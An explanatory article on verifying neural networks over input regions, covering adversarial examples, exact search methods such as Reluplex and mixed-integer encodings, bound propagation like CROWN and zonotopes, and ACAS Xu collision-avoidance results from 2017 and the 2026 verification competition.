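# Verifying a neural network's behaviour over a range of inputs: methods and their costs

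## What it means to verify a network over a range of inputs

Neural network verification means trying to prove statements about a trained neural network for every input in a stated range, not only for the inputs someone has tried. A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers from examples. Nobody writes down the rule the network follows, so its designers usually judge it by running it on examples they held back from training and counting the mistakes. This shows how the network performs on average, but not whether some untried input produces an output that must never occur, such as advice that turns two aircraft towards each other.

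A *verifier* is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs (the *input region*) and a condition on the output (the *property*). It tries either to prove the property for the whole region or to find an input in the region that breaks it. This can't show that a network is right in general. As Albarghouthi (2021) points out in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or to translate English into Hindi correctly, which is why people use neural networks for such tasks. But people can define narrower requirements, and a verifier can check those.

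### Where the question came from

*An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (Pulina and Tacchella, 2010) describes an early case, in which a very small network was trained to predict one coordinate of an industrial robot arm's tip from its six joint angles. All 141 training examples lay between −0.35 and 0.35 metres, the range the researchers considered safe, so they counted any prediction outside it as a fault. The network did well in ordinary tests, where its typical error was 0.024 metres and its largest 0.123. Yet the verifier found joint angles that pushed the prediction beyond ±0.35 metres, and even beyond ±0.55. The tightest range it could prove was ±0.575 metres, about 64% wider than the researchers wanted, and the proof took about six seconds for a network with three hidden neurons. At one set of angles found during verification, the network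 predicted 0.484 metres where the simulator gave 0.17, an error more than twice as large as any in the tests. *Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (2018), a review, dates the practical possibility of verification from this work.

Work on image classifiers then made the question much more urgent. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) started with correctly classified images and used optimisation to look for the smallest change to the pixels that would alter the network's answer. They found one for every image they tried. For AlexNet, a well-known classifier of the time, the change averaged about 0.0065 over 64 images, with pixel values running from 0 to 1, and a person can hardly see it. Inputs altered in this way are called *adversarial examples*. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014)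 reported that networks often give these wrong answers with high confidence, and described a fast way to produce such examples. Research on attacks, defences and possible explanations has continued since, recently with *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026). Proving that no adversarial example exists near a given image became the most-studied verification task.

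### The problem in symbols, and a small network

A *feedforward* network passes numbers through a series of layers in one direction. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before, adds a constant, and applies an *activation function* to the result. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A ReLU layer therefore turns a list of numbers x into max(0, Wx + b), where the matrix W holds the weights and the list b holds the constants. The last layer usually leaves out the ReLU. Chaining the layers gives a function f from inputs to outputs.

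Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, state the verification problem in one line. Given an input region X and a set Y of allowed outputs, show that

for every x in X, f(x) lies in Y.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and it computes

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
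- y = h1 + h2

X is a square. The property is y ≤ 2.5, so Y is the set of all numbers up to 2.5. For example, at x1 = 0.5 and x2 = −0.2, h1 is 0.3, h2 is 0.7 and y is 1. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same first layer in a larger worked example.

The property holds. The network simplifies to y = x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), and neither term can exceed 1, so y is at most 2, which it reaches whenever x1 = 1. This is 0.5 below the limit. If the limit were 1.9, the property would fail at x1 = 1, x2 = 0, where y is 2. An input inside the region for which the property fails is called a *counterexample*. One line of algebra is enough to check this network because it has only two neurons, but a network with thousands has no such shortcut and needs a verifier.

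### Why a grid of tests does not settle it

Testing a network at enough points to catch every failure is impractical when it has many inputs. With ten values for each input, the small two-input network needs 10 × 10 = 100 runs, and a network with five inputs needs 10⁵, or 100,000, which a computer can do quickly. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, so a network that takes it has 3,072 inputs and needs 10³⁰⁷² runs. Even with only two values per input, it needs 2³⁰⁷² runs, a number with 925 digits.

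A second problem is that the tests don't check the inputs between the grid points, even when the grid is small enough to test in full. For the small network above, we could divide each input's range into ten equal pieces and test every combination of the midpoints. The largest value of x1 on this grid is 0.9, so the largest y is 1.8. All 100 tests would support the claim that y ≤ 1.9, even though it is false.

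One could close the gaps with a limit on how steeply the output can change between neighbouring points. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such limits for each layer of AlexNet and got values between 2.75 and 11. The limit for the whole network is the product of the limits for its eight layers, which is close to 800,000. The real network may be far less steep, but a grid that relied on this figure would still have to be extremely fine, and it would also have far too many dimensions.

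### Regions

The choice of region depends largely on what the inputs mean. The yearly International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which runs verifiers on shared tasks and hardware, includes a good variety of regions. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, call one task an *instance*, which consists of a network, a region, a property and a time limit.

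When the inputs are physical quantities, it is natural to specify an interval for each one. The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions, have five inputs describing the state of the aircraft, and an engineer can say which combinations matter. A Collins Aerospace task uses a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. In the region to be verified, between 2 and 16 of those readings can vary by 5% to 40%.

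Pixels don't lend themselves to this. No set of intervals on pixel values describes "all pictures of a car". The usual region is therefore a ball around one particular image: every image whose pixel values all differ from the original's by at most some ε. A typical ε is 1/255, which is one step on the scale of 0 to 255 that image files use. (Measured this way, the "ball" is really a box with 3,072 sides of equal length.)

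When a network helps control a machine, its inputs describe the machine's *state*, such as its position and speed, and the region is a part of the space of possible states. The competition's cersyve tasks have two to six state variables and cover the whole bounded space, because a safety guarantee for a controller is of little use if it holds only near a few recorded states. Regions can also have shapes other than boxes, and another control task uses rings between two level lines of a function of the state.

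*Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) calls a property *local* if it covers a region around one sample input, and *global* if it doesn't depend on a sample. Global properties give stronger guarantees, but they are hard even to formulate for images and text. Most results for such inputs are therefore local, and a proof for one photograph doesn't guarantee the network's behaviour on another.

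### Properties

*Local robustness* means that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout a ball of inputs. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest. Let x0 be an image that belongs to class c. The network is locally robust at x0, at distance ε, if class c scores higher than every other class for every x whose values all lie within ε of the corresponding values of x0. Local robustness at x0 does not show how good the classifier is elsewhere. Singh and colleagues note that a network that gives the same answer to every input is robust but has very low accuracy.

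*Output limits* require a number to stay in a given range, as in the examples of the small network and the robot arm. They can be complex. In one competition task, a network predicts how to run an electricity grid, and the property limits how far its prediction may violate physical constraints, such as the maximum flow on a transmission line.

*Monotonicity* means that the output does not fall when an input rises. For example, databases use networks to estimate how many records a query will return, and broadening the query should not lower the estimate. The small network is monotone in x1 but not in x2. When x1 = 0, y drops from 1 to 0 as x2 rises from −1 to 0.

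Unlike the other two properties, monotonicity compares two runs of the network, but it still fits the formal statement. One can place two copies of the network side by side, treat the inputs x and x′ (with x′ the larger) as one long input, and require f(x′) − f(x) ≥ 0. The competition's file format could not express this directly until its new version came out in 2026, and Ladner and colleagues list monotonicity for ACAS Xu among that year's tasks. One can also verify monotonicity by proving that the derivative is never negative.

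### What a verifier can answer

A verifier can return four answers. *Proved* means that the property holds for the whole region. *Violated* means that it fails, and the verifier should provide a counterexample. *Unknown* means that the verifier finished without a conclusion, and *timeout* means that it ran out of time. In the competition's files, the specification describes a counterexample rather than the property, so "sat" (satisfiable) means violated and "unsat" means proved.

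An outsider can check a counterexample by running the network on it once, as the competition's organisers do. A bare "proved" has no comparable check. Because a wrong answer matters so much, it scores minus 150 points, while a correct result of either kind scores 10 and an unknown or timeout scores 0. The 2026 winner, a tool named α,β-CROWN, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182, out of 3,373 instances in the main track. About 200 remained unsettled.

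A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a property as proved when the property is false. It is *complete* if, given unlimited time, it always determines whether the property holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound. Suppose a verifier can establish for the small network only that y ≤ 4. This doesn't decide whether y ≤ 2.5, so a sound verifier that can get no further must answer "unknown". Many fast verifiers have this limitation because they work with a set of outputs somewhat larger than the real one. When the larger set exceeds the limit, they can't tell whether the real one does.

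A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time. Even for ordinary ReLU networks the robustness problem is NP-complete, so the time needed can increase very steeply as networks grow. The competition allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance, whereas the first attempts on these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Under a time limit, a complete verifier will sometimes return "timeout", which leaves the user knowing no more than an inconclusive result from an incomplete verifier would.

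### A proof, a statistic and a fruitless search

People use the word "verified" for results of quite different strength. A proof covers every input in the region, including rare ones, but none outside it. If the verifier is sound and correctly programmed, no attacker can find an exception inside the region.

A statistical statement comes from sampling and includes an error rate and a confidence level. If someone draws 4,603 inputs at random from the region and the property holds for all of them, they can say with 99% confidence that it fails for less than 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way. The required sample doesn't grow with the number of inputs or neurons, which makes sampling attractive for large networks. But the property may still fail for some inputs, and the location of those failures can matter more than their number. In one handwritten-digit network that Szegedy and colleagues tested,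 random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 caused no errors on the training images, while adversarial changes averaging 0.058 caused errors on all of them. They described adversarial examples as lying in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling hardly ever hits. A low failure rate may well be enough when inputs arise by chance, but it offers little protection against an opponent who chooses them.

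The weakest result is a search that found no counterexample. *Falsification* means looking for a counterexample by sampling or optimisation, without attempting a proof. It is often the quickest way to show that a property is false. If it finds no counterexample, the property may still be false, and there is no error rate unless the sampling was designed to give one. SobolBox, a falsification tool in the 2026 competition, estimates the range of the outputs from the points it has tried and reports "unsat" if that range stays within the limits. Its developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound", because the true range may be wider. The tool gave 204 of these answers in the main track, under the same label that other tools use for a proof.

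## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: exact search

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It compares the position and speed of the aircraft that carries it, the *ownship*, with those of a nearby *intruder*, and advises the ownship whether to turn. Its developers had stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so they trained neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier tools could handle. ACAS Xu has been the standard test case for exact verification since.

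The system has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds). Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. Each has six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons, 300 in total, and five outputs, which are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

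Engineers had already tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulations, like a grid, leave the inputs between tested points unchecked.

### Two of the ten properties

Katz and colleagues wrote down ten properties, each with intervals for the inputs. Property 3 describes an intruder straight ahead and approaching:

- the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees) of the ownship's nose
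- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way
- the ownship flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

In this region the network must never answer "clear of conflict".

Property 7 covers a much larger region. The distance ranges from 0 to 60,760 feet, both angles can take any value, the ownship flies at 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder flies at 0 to 1,200. The property applies only to the network used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft have 100 seconds left before they lose vertical separation. That network should never advise a strong turn.

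### One linear program for each pattern

A ReLU neuron is *on* if its weighted sum is positive and *off* if it isn't. This switch is the only nonlinear part of the network. Once we fix the state of every neuron, each neuron's weighted sum and the network's outputs are linear functions of the inputs. The condition that a neuron is on (or off) is then a linear inequality. Finding the largest value of a linear function under linear inequalities is a *linear program*, and computers solve even large ones quickly.

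The small network from the previous section has two neurons, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and its output is y = h1 + h2. With both inputs between −1 and 1, there are four patterns to check.

| h1 | h2 | Where the pattern occurs | Output | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2·x1 | 2, at x1 = 1 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | 2, at (1, 1) |
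| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | x1 − x2 | 2, at (1, −1) |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

y is at most 2 under every pattern, so y ≤ 2.5 holds everywhere in the square. The method is exact because the four regions cover every input, and in each region the linear formula equals the network's output.

Property 3 can be checked the same way. For each pattern, the linear program has five unknowns, 300 inequalities that fix the neurons' states, the limits of the input region, and four more inequalities requiring "clear of conflict" to score no higher than each of the other four answers. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no pattern has a solution, the property holds. But 300 neurons allow 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one. The methods below all try to avoid checking most of them.

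### Reluplex: repair first, split later

The *simplex method* is a standard way to solve linear programs. It starts by giving every variable a value so that the equations hold, although some values may lie outside their limits. It then repeatedly picks a variable that is outside its limits and moves it back, changing others to keep the equations true. It stops when every variable is within its limits, or when no change to the others can bring an out-of-limits variable back, which means there is no solution.

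Reluplex extends this tolerance to the neurons. Each neuron gets two variables, z for its weighted sum and h for the value it passes on, and for a while h may differ from max(0, z). Suppose we ask whether the small network has an input with y ≥ 1.9. One possible run goes like this:

1. All variables start at 0. Since y is too low, the program raises it to 1.9, and sets h1 to 1.9 to keep y = h1 + h2 true.
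2. Now h1 is 1.9 but z1 is 0. The program raises z1 to 1.9 as well. Because z1 = x1 + x2, the inputs have to add up to 1.9, and x1 = 1, x2 = 0.9 does this within their limits.
3. These inputs make z2 = 0.1, while h2 is still 0. The program raises h2 to 0.1, which brings y to 2.

Everything now agrees, and the program has found its input without ever trying out a neuron as on or off.

Such repairs can't prove that no solution exists, because they might repeat forever. So when Reluplex has repaired the same neuron five times, it *splits*, searching once with the neuron on and once with it off. Suppose we ask for y ≥ 2.5 and split on the first neuron. With h1 off, y equals h2, which can't exceed 2, so this half has no solution, whether the second neuron is on or off. With h1 on, a second split gives the first two rows of the table, making three cases in total instead of four.

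In larger networks this saves a great deal of work. The program keeps tightening the limits on its variables, and tighter limits often show that a neuron can only be on, or only off, in the part still being searched. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled all the others. For property 3 they needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks, and the deepest chain of nested splits averaged 22.

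They also compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, allowing four hours per question. Two of the solvers answered none, and two others answered two questions each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three within about a second and timed out on the other five. According to its logs, it was fast when it needed no splits and got stuck as soon as it did. Reluplex answered all eight, taking between 2 and 93 seconds for each.

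### Writing on and off as 1 and 0

Gurobi's poor result was partly due to the way the researchers had written the problem for it. Optimisers of this type solve *mixed-integer programs*, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a neuron, we need limits l and u such that l ≤ z ≤ u, with l negative and u positive, and a new variable a that is 0 or 1. The neuron then becomes

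- h ≥ z
- h ≥ 0
- h ≤ z − l(1 − a)
- h ≤ u·a.

If a = 1, the third line becomes h ≤ z, which together with the first gives h = z. The second line then means that z can't be negative. If a = 0, the last line becomes h ≤ 0, which together with the second gives h = 0, and the first line then means that z can't be positive. The remaining line in each case has no effect because z always stays within its limits, so the encoding is exact.

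The optimiser first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. If this relaxed problem has no solution, the property holds. Otherwise the optimiser fixes one a at 0 and at 1, and solves the relaxed problem again for each case. How soon it can stop depends on the limits l and u. In the small network, each z lies between −2 and 2, and with these limits the relaxed problem gives y ≤ 3. This doesn't prove y ≤ 2.5, but two splits are enough to prove it. With limits of −1,000 and 1,000, which are also valid, the relaxed problem gives only y ≤ 1,001. Katz and colleagues had used one very large constant for all limits.

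Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, put more effort into computing the limits. Their program first computes rough limits by simple interval arithmetic. It then solves linear programs to get better limits only for neurons that still look *unstable*, meaning that they might be on or off within the region. A neuron that turns out to be always on or always off needs no variable *a*. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the final search took 0.08 seconds per image on average, but 56 seconds when they computed the limits for all possible images instead of the small ball around each image. In searches for the smallest change that fools a classifier, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and it could handle image networks with over 100,000 ReLU neurons. These results depended on regions small enough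 to leave most neurons stable.

### Following only the patterns that occur

Many of the 2³⁰⁰ patterns don't occur for any input. For example, if we restrict the small network to x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2, both neurons are always on and only one pattern remains. We can also expect far fewer patterns when a network has few inputs, because each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary. Fifty such boundaries cut a five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 pieces, whereas fifty neurons that switched on and off independently would have 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵.

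Star-set methods take advantage of this by carrying the whole input region through the network. A *star set* consists of a centre, a list of directions, and linear inequalities that limit how far the set extends along them. Applying a layer's weights changes the centre and the directions. The program cuts the set in two only at a neuron that is on for one part of the set and off for the other, and it sets the neuron's value to zero in the "off" part. Each final piece belongs to a pattern that actually occurs, and the program checks whether any piece contains a forbidden output. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes another way to visit these pieces, moving through the linear regions one at a time and solving linear programs in each.

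*Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) notes that Reluplex and its successor Marabou determine only whether an unsafe output exists, while set methods compute all the outputs the network can produce. This takes more work than a yes-or-no answer requires, but it can show every input that breaks a property, which is more useful to an engineer than a single such input. Set methods can also be faster. *NNV* (2020) reports that its exact star method took a total of 470 seconds on property 4 across all 45 networks, using four processor cores, which was 25 times faster than Reluplex and 18 times faster than Marabou. An approximate version finished in 19 seconds but left 13 networks undecided.

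The tool nnenum combines the two approaches. It uses several levels of approximation but can still fall back on exact star sets. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (2023) applies star sets to functions other than ReLU that are also made of straight pieces, such as a step from 0 to 1.

### Cutting the input box

A verifier can also split the input region instead of splitting on neurons. It first computes quick, rough limits on the output for the whole region. If these are too loose, it cuts the region into smaller boxes and does the same for each. The neurons' sums vary less in a smaller box, so fewer neurons are unstable and the limits are closer to the output's true range.

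For the small network, the simplest limit is the sum of the largest values that h1 and h2 can take separately. Over the whole square this is 2 + 2 = 4. If we cut the range of x2 into four equal strips, the limit falls to 2.5 in the worst strip, which proves the property. In the strip where x2 lies between 0.5 and 1, for example, h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 0.5. Cutting x1 instead would not help, because the strip with the largest x1 would still have a limit of 4. A tool therefore needs a good rule for choosing which input to cut. PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, uses such rules for small networks.

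Cutting the input range into boxes works well for ACAS Xu because halving all five inputs gives 32 boxes, whereas halving all 3,072 inputs of a colour image would give 2³⁰⁷². Cutting also takes longer the closer the limit to be proved is to the true maximum. With strips of width w, the computed limit for the small network is 2 + w, so strips could never prove y ≤ 2, even though it is true. To be complete, a verifier has to combine cutting with an exact method for such cases.

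### From days to seconds

Katz and colleagues needed about ten days of computing for the cases they finished, and five others ran out of time. The table compares their results with those of the 2026 competition, which limited each instance to 116 seconds. Ladner and colleagues list the 2026 results by instance number, which appears to follow the order of the properties.

| Property | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
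|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 41 proved in 110 hours, 4 timeouts | 45 proved |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" does not get the worst score | 1 proved, 35 violated, 23 hours | 6 proved, 39 violated |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved, 7.8 hours | 42 proved, 3 violated |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying away: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved, 3.5 hours | 42 proved, 3 violated |
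| 5. Near intruder from the left: "strong right" | proved, 5.4 hours | proved |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | proved, 50 hours | proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timeout | violated |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | violated, 11 hours | violated |
| 9. Near intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | proved, 28 hours | proved |
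| 10. Far-away intruder: "clear of conflict" | proved, 5.5 hours | proved |

The competition runs the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 instances. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck, settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound on graphics processors, and Vibecheck's developers wrote it with an AI coding assistant. PyRAT proved property 1 for all 45 networks in little more than a minute in total, excluding start-up time. α,β-CROWN settled property 7, on which Reluplex had timed out, in 0.37 seconds, because the property is false and a counterexample was easy to find. Hardware has improved a lot since 2017, but it can't be the main reason for these results, because the star-set tool nnenum settled 183 instances without a graphics processor, though it received a penalty on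 one more.

For property 2 the two columns don't quite match. Katz and colleagues reported violations in 35 of the 36 networks they checked, while the 2026 results show violations in 34 of them. Either the competition's files define the property slightly differently, or Reluplex was wrong about one network. The second explanation is quite possible, because Reluplex calculates with rounded numbers for speed, and Katz and colleagues wrote that their safeguards against rounding errors did not guarantee soundness.

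The best tools now solve the ACAS Xu benchmark, but exact search can still be slow in general. The verification problem is NP-complete, and even on these networks the running time rises steeply with the size of the input region. Katz and colleagues proved local robustness around one input point in 6 seconds when each input value could change by up to 0.01, but the proof took four hours when each could change by up to 0.1.

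### What such a proof leaves out

A proof of property 3 covers one run of one network and assumes that the sensors supply correct inputs. If they report an intruder 5,000 feet away when it is really 1,700 feet away, the network receives an input outside the region, and the proof does not apply to its output.

The proof also does not cover the aircraft's motion. Katz and colleagues left open whether following the advice avoids a collision, and suggested combining their method with other researchers' work on flight paths. In property 3, the two aircraft are less than 1,800 feet apart and approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the network first gives its advice at that point, the advice comes too late, even if it is right. Checking whether the network also gives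 the right advice earlier would require another property, or an analysis of the whole encounter over time.

The choice of properties is also a human judgement, and a violation may mean that the property is wrong. When property 2 failed for 35 networks, the researchers decided this was acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so after advising a turn they can give "clear of conflict" the worst score even if the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues had left out the three networks that now violate properties 3 and 4. These networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least a minute remains before the aircraft lose vertical separation, so "clear of conflict" may well be a sensible answer there. The counterexample to property 8, however, confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that engineers had already noticed in simulations, and they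 planned to retrain the network.

Checking ten properties also leaves much of the networks' behaviour unexamined. The 2026 competition added 50 monotonicity tasks for ACAS Xu networks, and the networks violated monotonicity in all 50.

### What aviation regulators make of it

In Europe, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) would have to find such proofs convincing. In April 2023, EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a report on how formal methods could contribute to *learning assurance*, the part of the agency's AI plans that concerns how developers build and check a trained model. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification, and neural network verification is one of them. The project proposed using them to meet several certification objectives.

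Its practical example was predicting a component's remaining life, which is also the subject of the Collins Aerospace competition task. That task has three convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights along the whole series of sensor readings. The properties require that small changes in the readings don't change the prediction too much, that the prediction moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%, and that it stays in an expected range when the inputs lie in given ranges. In 2026, seven tools settled all 62 instances, proving 45 and finding counterexamples for 17. The networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but at most 16 of them vary in the robustness tasks, so the regions have few dimensions, as with ACAS Xu.

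This showed that the tools can handle a realistic aviation network, but it didn't settle how much a proof counts towards approval. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a later project on approving machine learning, describes the agency's concept papers as the basis of its guidance and says they left several areas in need of research into "efficient and practicable means of compliance". The guidance named objectives but didn't prescribe tools or methods for meeting them. A manufacturer could therefore submit a proof as evidence, but had to argue for itself which objective the proof met and why the properties it proved were the right ones.

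## A deliberately simple verifier: fast bounds without search

SuperSimple is a verifier that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University entered in the 2026 competition as a baseline. It first looks for a counterexample and, if it finds none, computes bounds on the network's output with a method called CROWN. If these are too loose to prove the property, it tries a more careful version, α-CROWN, and answers "unknown" if that fails too. Unlike the exact methods used on ACAS Xu, it never splits on a neuron or divides the input region, so it is fast but incomplete. According to the tool description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce, SuperSimple is meant to show how much a non-expert can verify with modest computing resources. It can also reveal benchmarks that have become so easy that they no longer separate good verifiers from simple ones.

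### Following the gradient to a counterexample

SuperSimple searches for counterexamples by *projected gradient descent*. It starts at a point in the input region and computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes with each input. It then moves the inputs a small step in the direction that brings the property closer to failing. If the step leaves the region, the program moves the point back to the nearest one inside (the "projection"). Suppose the property for the small network is y ≤ 1.9, which is false, and the search starts at x1 = 0.2, x2 = 0.1. Both neurons are on there, so y = 2·x1 and only x1 matters. With steps of 0.25, x1 rises to 0.45, 0.7 and 0.95, and the fourth step ends at the edge of the region, where x1 = 1 and y = 2. Each step takes one run of the network and one gradient calculation. But a search that starts at x1 = −0.5, x2 = 0.2 never moves, because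 both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. Tools therefore usually try several starting points, but they can still miss counterexamples. On a 2026 benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples, SuperSimple found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45.

### Interval bounds

The second stage is *bound propagation*, which computes limits on each layer's values from those of the layer before, until it reaches the output. It belongs to *abstract interpretation*, a way of analysing programs by calculating with sets that contain all possible values instead of single values. Singh and colleagues call this the most popular framework for analysing realistic networks efficiently.

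The simplest version keeps one interval per neuron. To find the largest possible value of a weighted sum, it takes the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the smallest value it does the opposite. ReLU then turns negative limits into zero. For the small network this gives:

1. x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1.
2. x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 each lie between −2 and 2.
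3. h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 2.
4. y lies between 0 and 4.

The true range is 0 to 2, so the lower limit is exact but the upper one is twice the true maximum. The first neuron reaches 2 only when x2 = 1, and the second only when x2 = −1. The intervals don't show that both neurons depend on the same x2, so the method adds two maxima that can't occur together. In a deep network this can happen at every layer, and the limits soon become far wider than the true range.

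### A line above and a line below

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) avoid much of this loss by using linear functions as bounds. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because its output is either always zero or always equal to its weighted sum z. For an unstable neuron, where z lies between a negative l and a positive u, they bound the ReLU with one straight line above it and one below.

The upper line connects the two ends of the graph. ReLU gives 0 at z = l and u at z = u, so the line rises by u over a distance of u − l:

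h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any other line that stays above the graph is at least as high everywhere between l and u, so this one is the best choice. In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, and the formula becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

Here x2 cancels out, which could not happen with plain intervals.

In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron in the last hidden layer with a line, rewrites the result in terms of the layer before, and repeats this until only the network's inputs remain. Then it substitutes the limits on those inputs. For an upper limit on the output, it uses the upper line for neurons with a positive coefficient and the lower line for neurons with a negative one. For example, an upper limit on h1 − h2 uses the upper line for h1 and the lower line for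 h2.

DeepPoly bounds each neuron's value with two numbers and two linear functions of the neurons that feed into it (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025, *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*). Each activation function needs its own linear bounds, and someone has to prove that they stay on the correct side of the function whatever the lower and upper limits on its input. Gu and colleagues had a language model propose the formulas. A solver then either proved that a formula was sound or returned a case in which it failed, and a score for how far the formula was from being sound guided the next attempt. They obtained a sound formula for HardSigmoid, a function that is 0 below −3, 1 above 3, and a straight line in between. They knew of no earlier DeepPoly formula for it that was sound in all cases. The language model's mistakes do no harm here, because the solver has to approve the result.

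### Choosing the lower line

For the lower line there is a choice. Any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 stays below the ReLU: when z is positive, αz is at most z, and when z is negative, αz is at most 0. If we use the same α for both neurons of the small network, then

y ≥ α(x1 + x2) + α(x1 − x2) = 2α·x1 ≥ −2α.

With α = 1 the lower limit is −2, and with α = 0 it is 0, the true minimum. But α = 0 isn't always best. If x1 varies only between 0.5 and 1, both neurons are still unstable and the same formula gives a lower limit of α, so α = 1 gives the true minimum of 1, while α = 0 gives only 0.

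A simple rule is to set α to 0 or 1, whichever leaves less area between the two lines. That is 1 if u is larger than −l, and 0 if it is smaller. The rule is applied to each neuron separately, but the best slope also depends on the rest of the network and on the quantity we want to bound. For the whole square, u equals −l, so both slopes leave the same area and the rule doesn't determine which to use.

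α-CROWN instead treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient ascent, in much the same way as training adjusts weights. On the whole square, the lower limit is −2α, which rises by 2 for each unit that α falls. Starting from α = 1 with a step size of 0.1, the program lowers α by 0.2 each time and reaches 0 after five steps, while the limit rises from −2 to 0. Because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid limit, the program can stop at any point and still have a sound result. It doesn't need to find the best slopes.

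### Zonotopes

Zonotopes are another way to keep track of shared inputs. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, define a zonotope as the set of points reached from a centre by adding a multiple, between −1 and 1, of each direction in a list. Each neuron's value is then a constant plus multiples of shared variables e1, e2, …, each between −1 and 1. Weighted sums keep this form exactly, but an unstable ReLU would break it, so the method approximates the ReLU by a sloping band and adds a new variable for the position within the band.

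In the small network, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The upper edge of the band is the line z/2 + 1 from before, and the lower edge is the parallel line z/2. This gives

- h1 = (e1 + e2)/2 + 1/2 + e3/2
- h2 = (e1 − e2)/2 + 1/2 + e4/2
- y = e1 + 1 + e3/2 + e4/2.

The variable e2 cancels, as x2 did earlier. The remaining terms can add or subtract at most 2, so y lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit equals CROWN's. The lower limit equals CROWN's for α = 1/2, because the edges of an ordinary zonotope's band must be parallel, so the lower slope can't be chosen freely.

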